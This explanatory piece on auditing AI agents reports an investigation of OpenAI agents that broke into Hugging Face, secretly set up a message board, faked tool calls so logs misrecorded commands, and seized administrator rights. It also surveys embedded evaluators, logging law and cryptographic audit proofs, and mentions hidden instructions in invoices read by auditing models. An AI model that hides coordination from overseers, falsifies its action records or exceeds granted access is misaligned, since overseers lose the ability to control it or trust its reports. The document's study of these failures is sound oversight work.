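After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited outsiders to examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the investigators' access in unusual detail. Two of them work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits, instead of the two days originally planned.

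OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of a message board that the agents had secretly set up, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

The investigators couldn't run the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers. They also couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, similar message boards during training since May, and a break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations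 from the agents' reasoning. The investigators say the removals were not important to their conclusions, except where noted.

This falls well short of what METR considers necessary for a thorough investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

The team first received about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After the team pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 more or less complete transcripts from a broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check coverage, the team drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked in the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. It estimated that the transcripts included the agents behind well over 95 percent of the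 board's activity. Any auditor can use this method when two records of the same events exist, such as a company's payment log and its bank statement.

The agents had also worked on falsifying the records. At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained tool calls in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases the team found were small tests. The team saw no agent successfully delete old entries, but couldn't rule this out, because agents had gained administrator rights on the system that held the message board before OpenAI copied it.

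Outside witnesses for the log would have exposed later deletions but not the faked tool calls, which were already false when the system recorded them. A log of an agent's actions therefore has to come from a component that the agent can't alter, and checking this is part of auditing the gate.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the team had to delegate most of the reading to AI agents. It estimates it used about $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which contained serious mistakes. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code with a harmless-looking description, but didn't make clear that this was deceptive.

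The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis, but isn't confident that they would have noticed.

This is the best evidence for and against AI auditors. The team could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without them, but it had to accept conclusions that it couldn't fully check. To audit a payment log, a company should use a model from a different developer than the one behind its purchasing agent, and test it with planted faults. The auditing model will also read text that fraudsters wrote, including any instructions hidden in a letter or invoice, so it should be able to flag an entry or hold a payment, but never to release one.

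### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. By the start of December, the two companies had kept this promise to very different degrees.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction without revealing the redacted content.

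Anthropic is developing three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. At the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge. Only METR has the third level, which adds access like an employee's. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, grades whole audits instead of access. Its four levels run from a time-limited system audit to continuous verification designed to withstand deception.

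OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular type. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

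Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* acknowledges that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. The limit on publication is serious because OpenAI has said the model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal prototype it never intended to release.

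In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves those employees in advance, at least in Apollo's case. thezvi adds in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a company with this much control over an investigation shouldn't call it independent.

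OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes procedures for resolving disputes and disclosing conflicts of interest. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors.

Some restrictions are easy to defend. A company has good reason to protect trade secrets, and *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, which is normal practice for security flaws. Control over whom assessors may interview is more damaging, because employees often know about undocumented failures. Assessors' right to publish OpenAI's refusals is a partial remedy. If Transluce reports that OpenAI withheld a dataset, readers at least know what evidence is missing.

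The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs contrasts METR's six people with the large teams that examine big banks, and expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. Krell's company sells security services, but his point about team size is reasonable.

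Even perfect access at Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't let evaluators audit the purchasing agent's gate, because the gate and its log belong to the customer, and METR can't see customer data at Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could discover that a model tends to evade controls, which would be useful for the company to know, but someone else would have to discover that an administrator had shortened the waiting period.

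### What the law covers

Legal duties to keep logs and legal duties to admit auditors mostly fall on different organisations.

| Law or agreement | Who it concerns | Does it reach gates or logs? | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Logs | Not under this article |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of the most capable models | Company practices | Annual, from 2028 |
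| California SB 813, as introduced | Developers who seek certification | Only if the certifier's standards include them | By private certifiers |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | AI auditors | No | Would register the auditors |
| White House accord | The companies that signed | Company controls | Yes, but voluntary |

Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Under other articles, providers and users must keep the logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can request them. The amending law of July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval.

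Article 12 doesn't require hash chains, outside witnesses or any other protection against the log's operator. The company in the example probably has no duty under it, because a purchasing agent that pays suppliers isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

European payment law comes closest to requiring audits of a gate. The regulation that ties a payment approval to its amount and payee also requires banks to have their security measures tested and audited by operationally independent auditors with expertise in IT security and payments. This requirement covers the bank's controls but not the company's own gate, where the administrator changed the rule.

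The Illinois audits cover how frontier developers manage risk. They could lead to better models and safer internal testing, but an auditor would have no reason to open a customer's payment log. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models, and certified developers would have had a defence in some lawsuits. That defence would give developers a reason to seek certification, but it could also make them look for the most lenient certifier, as factories in Gujarat looked for lenient auditors. AB 1405, as introduced, would have set up a state register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

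The White House accord of September 2026 commits its signatories to using outside auditors, but nobody can enforce it in court. It has still had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its new assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The article also describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 showing a loss of control at OpenAI. A court can impose consequences that an embedded evaluator can't, but only after the harm has occurred, and it will have to rely on whatever records survive.

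### What proofs leave to trust

Cryptographic evidence reduces how much everyone has to trust an auditor, and how much the auditor has to trust the company. Wijk and colleagues had to rely on OpenAI's searches to find the relevant transcripts and had to estimate what was missing. If OpenAI had committed each agent's actions to a witnessed log as they happened, the team could have counted the entries and asked for any it hadn't received. OpenAI could still have refused to hand them over, but it couldn't have hidden that they were missing.

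Zero-knowledge proofs also let an auditor check claims without seeing secrets such as a model's weights or the company's list of suppliers, so the auditor can't leak or sell that data.

The largest gain may be that other people can check the auditor. In Gujarat, staff from the engineering colleges had to travel to factories to repeat readings, so they repeated only a fifth of them. Anyone who has an inclusion proof and the signed root can check the proof in a fraction of a second. An audit firm that falsely reports that proofs are valid takes a large risk if the bank runs the same check on every payment.

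For the purchasing agent, this suggests dividing the work among several parties. The company's internal auditors check the log every day, using an AI system to sort the entries. The bank's software checks the policy signatures and inclusion proofs, and refuses payments that lack them. Once a year, an outside firm reviews the code, the policy and the custody of the keys. An insurer or trade association should assign this firm at random, pay it from a common fund and test it with planted faults. The developer publishes the gate's code and fixes any problems the others find.

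This is a lot for one company to do alone, but companies that use the same gate could share the cost of reviewing its code. Each would still need a separate review of its own policies and keys.

The outside firm still needs people the company can trust, because no proof covers some of its most important work. It has to look for a second bank key left over from testing, confirm that the agent can't alter the component that records its actions, and compare some entries with the original invoices. It also has to find out whether an alarm on a Friday evening reaches anyone who can stop payments. When it sees that two people signed the change from thirty days to three, it has to ask them why and decide whether to believe the answer.
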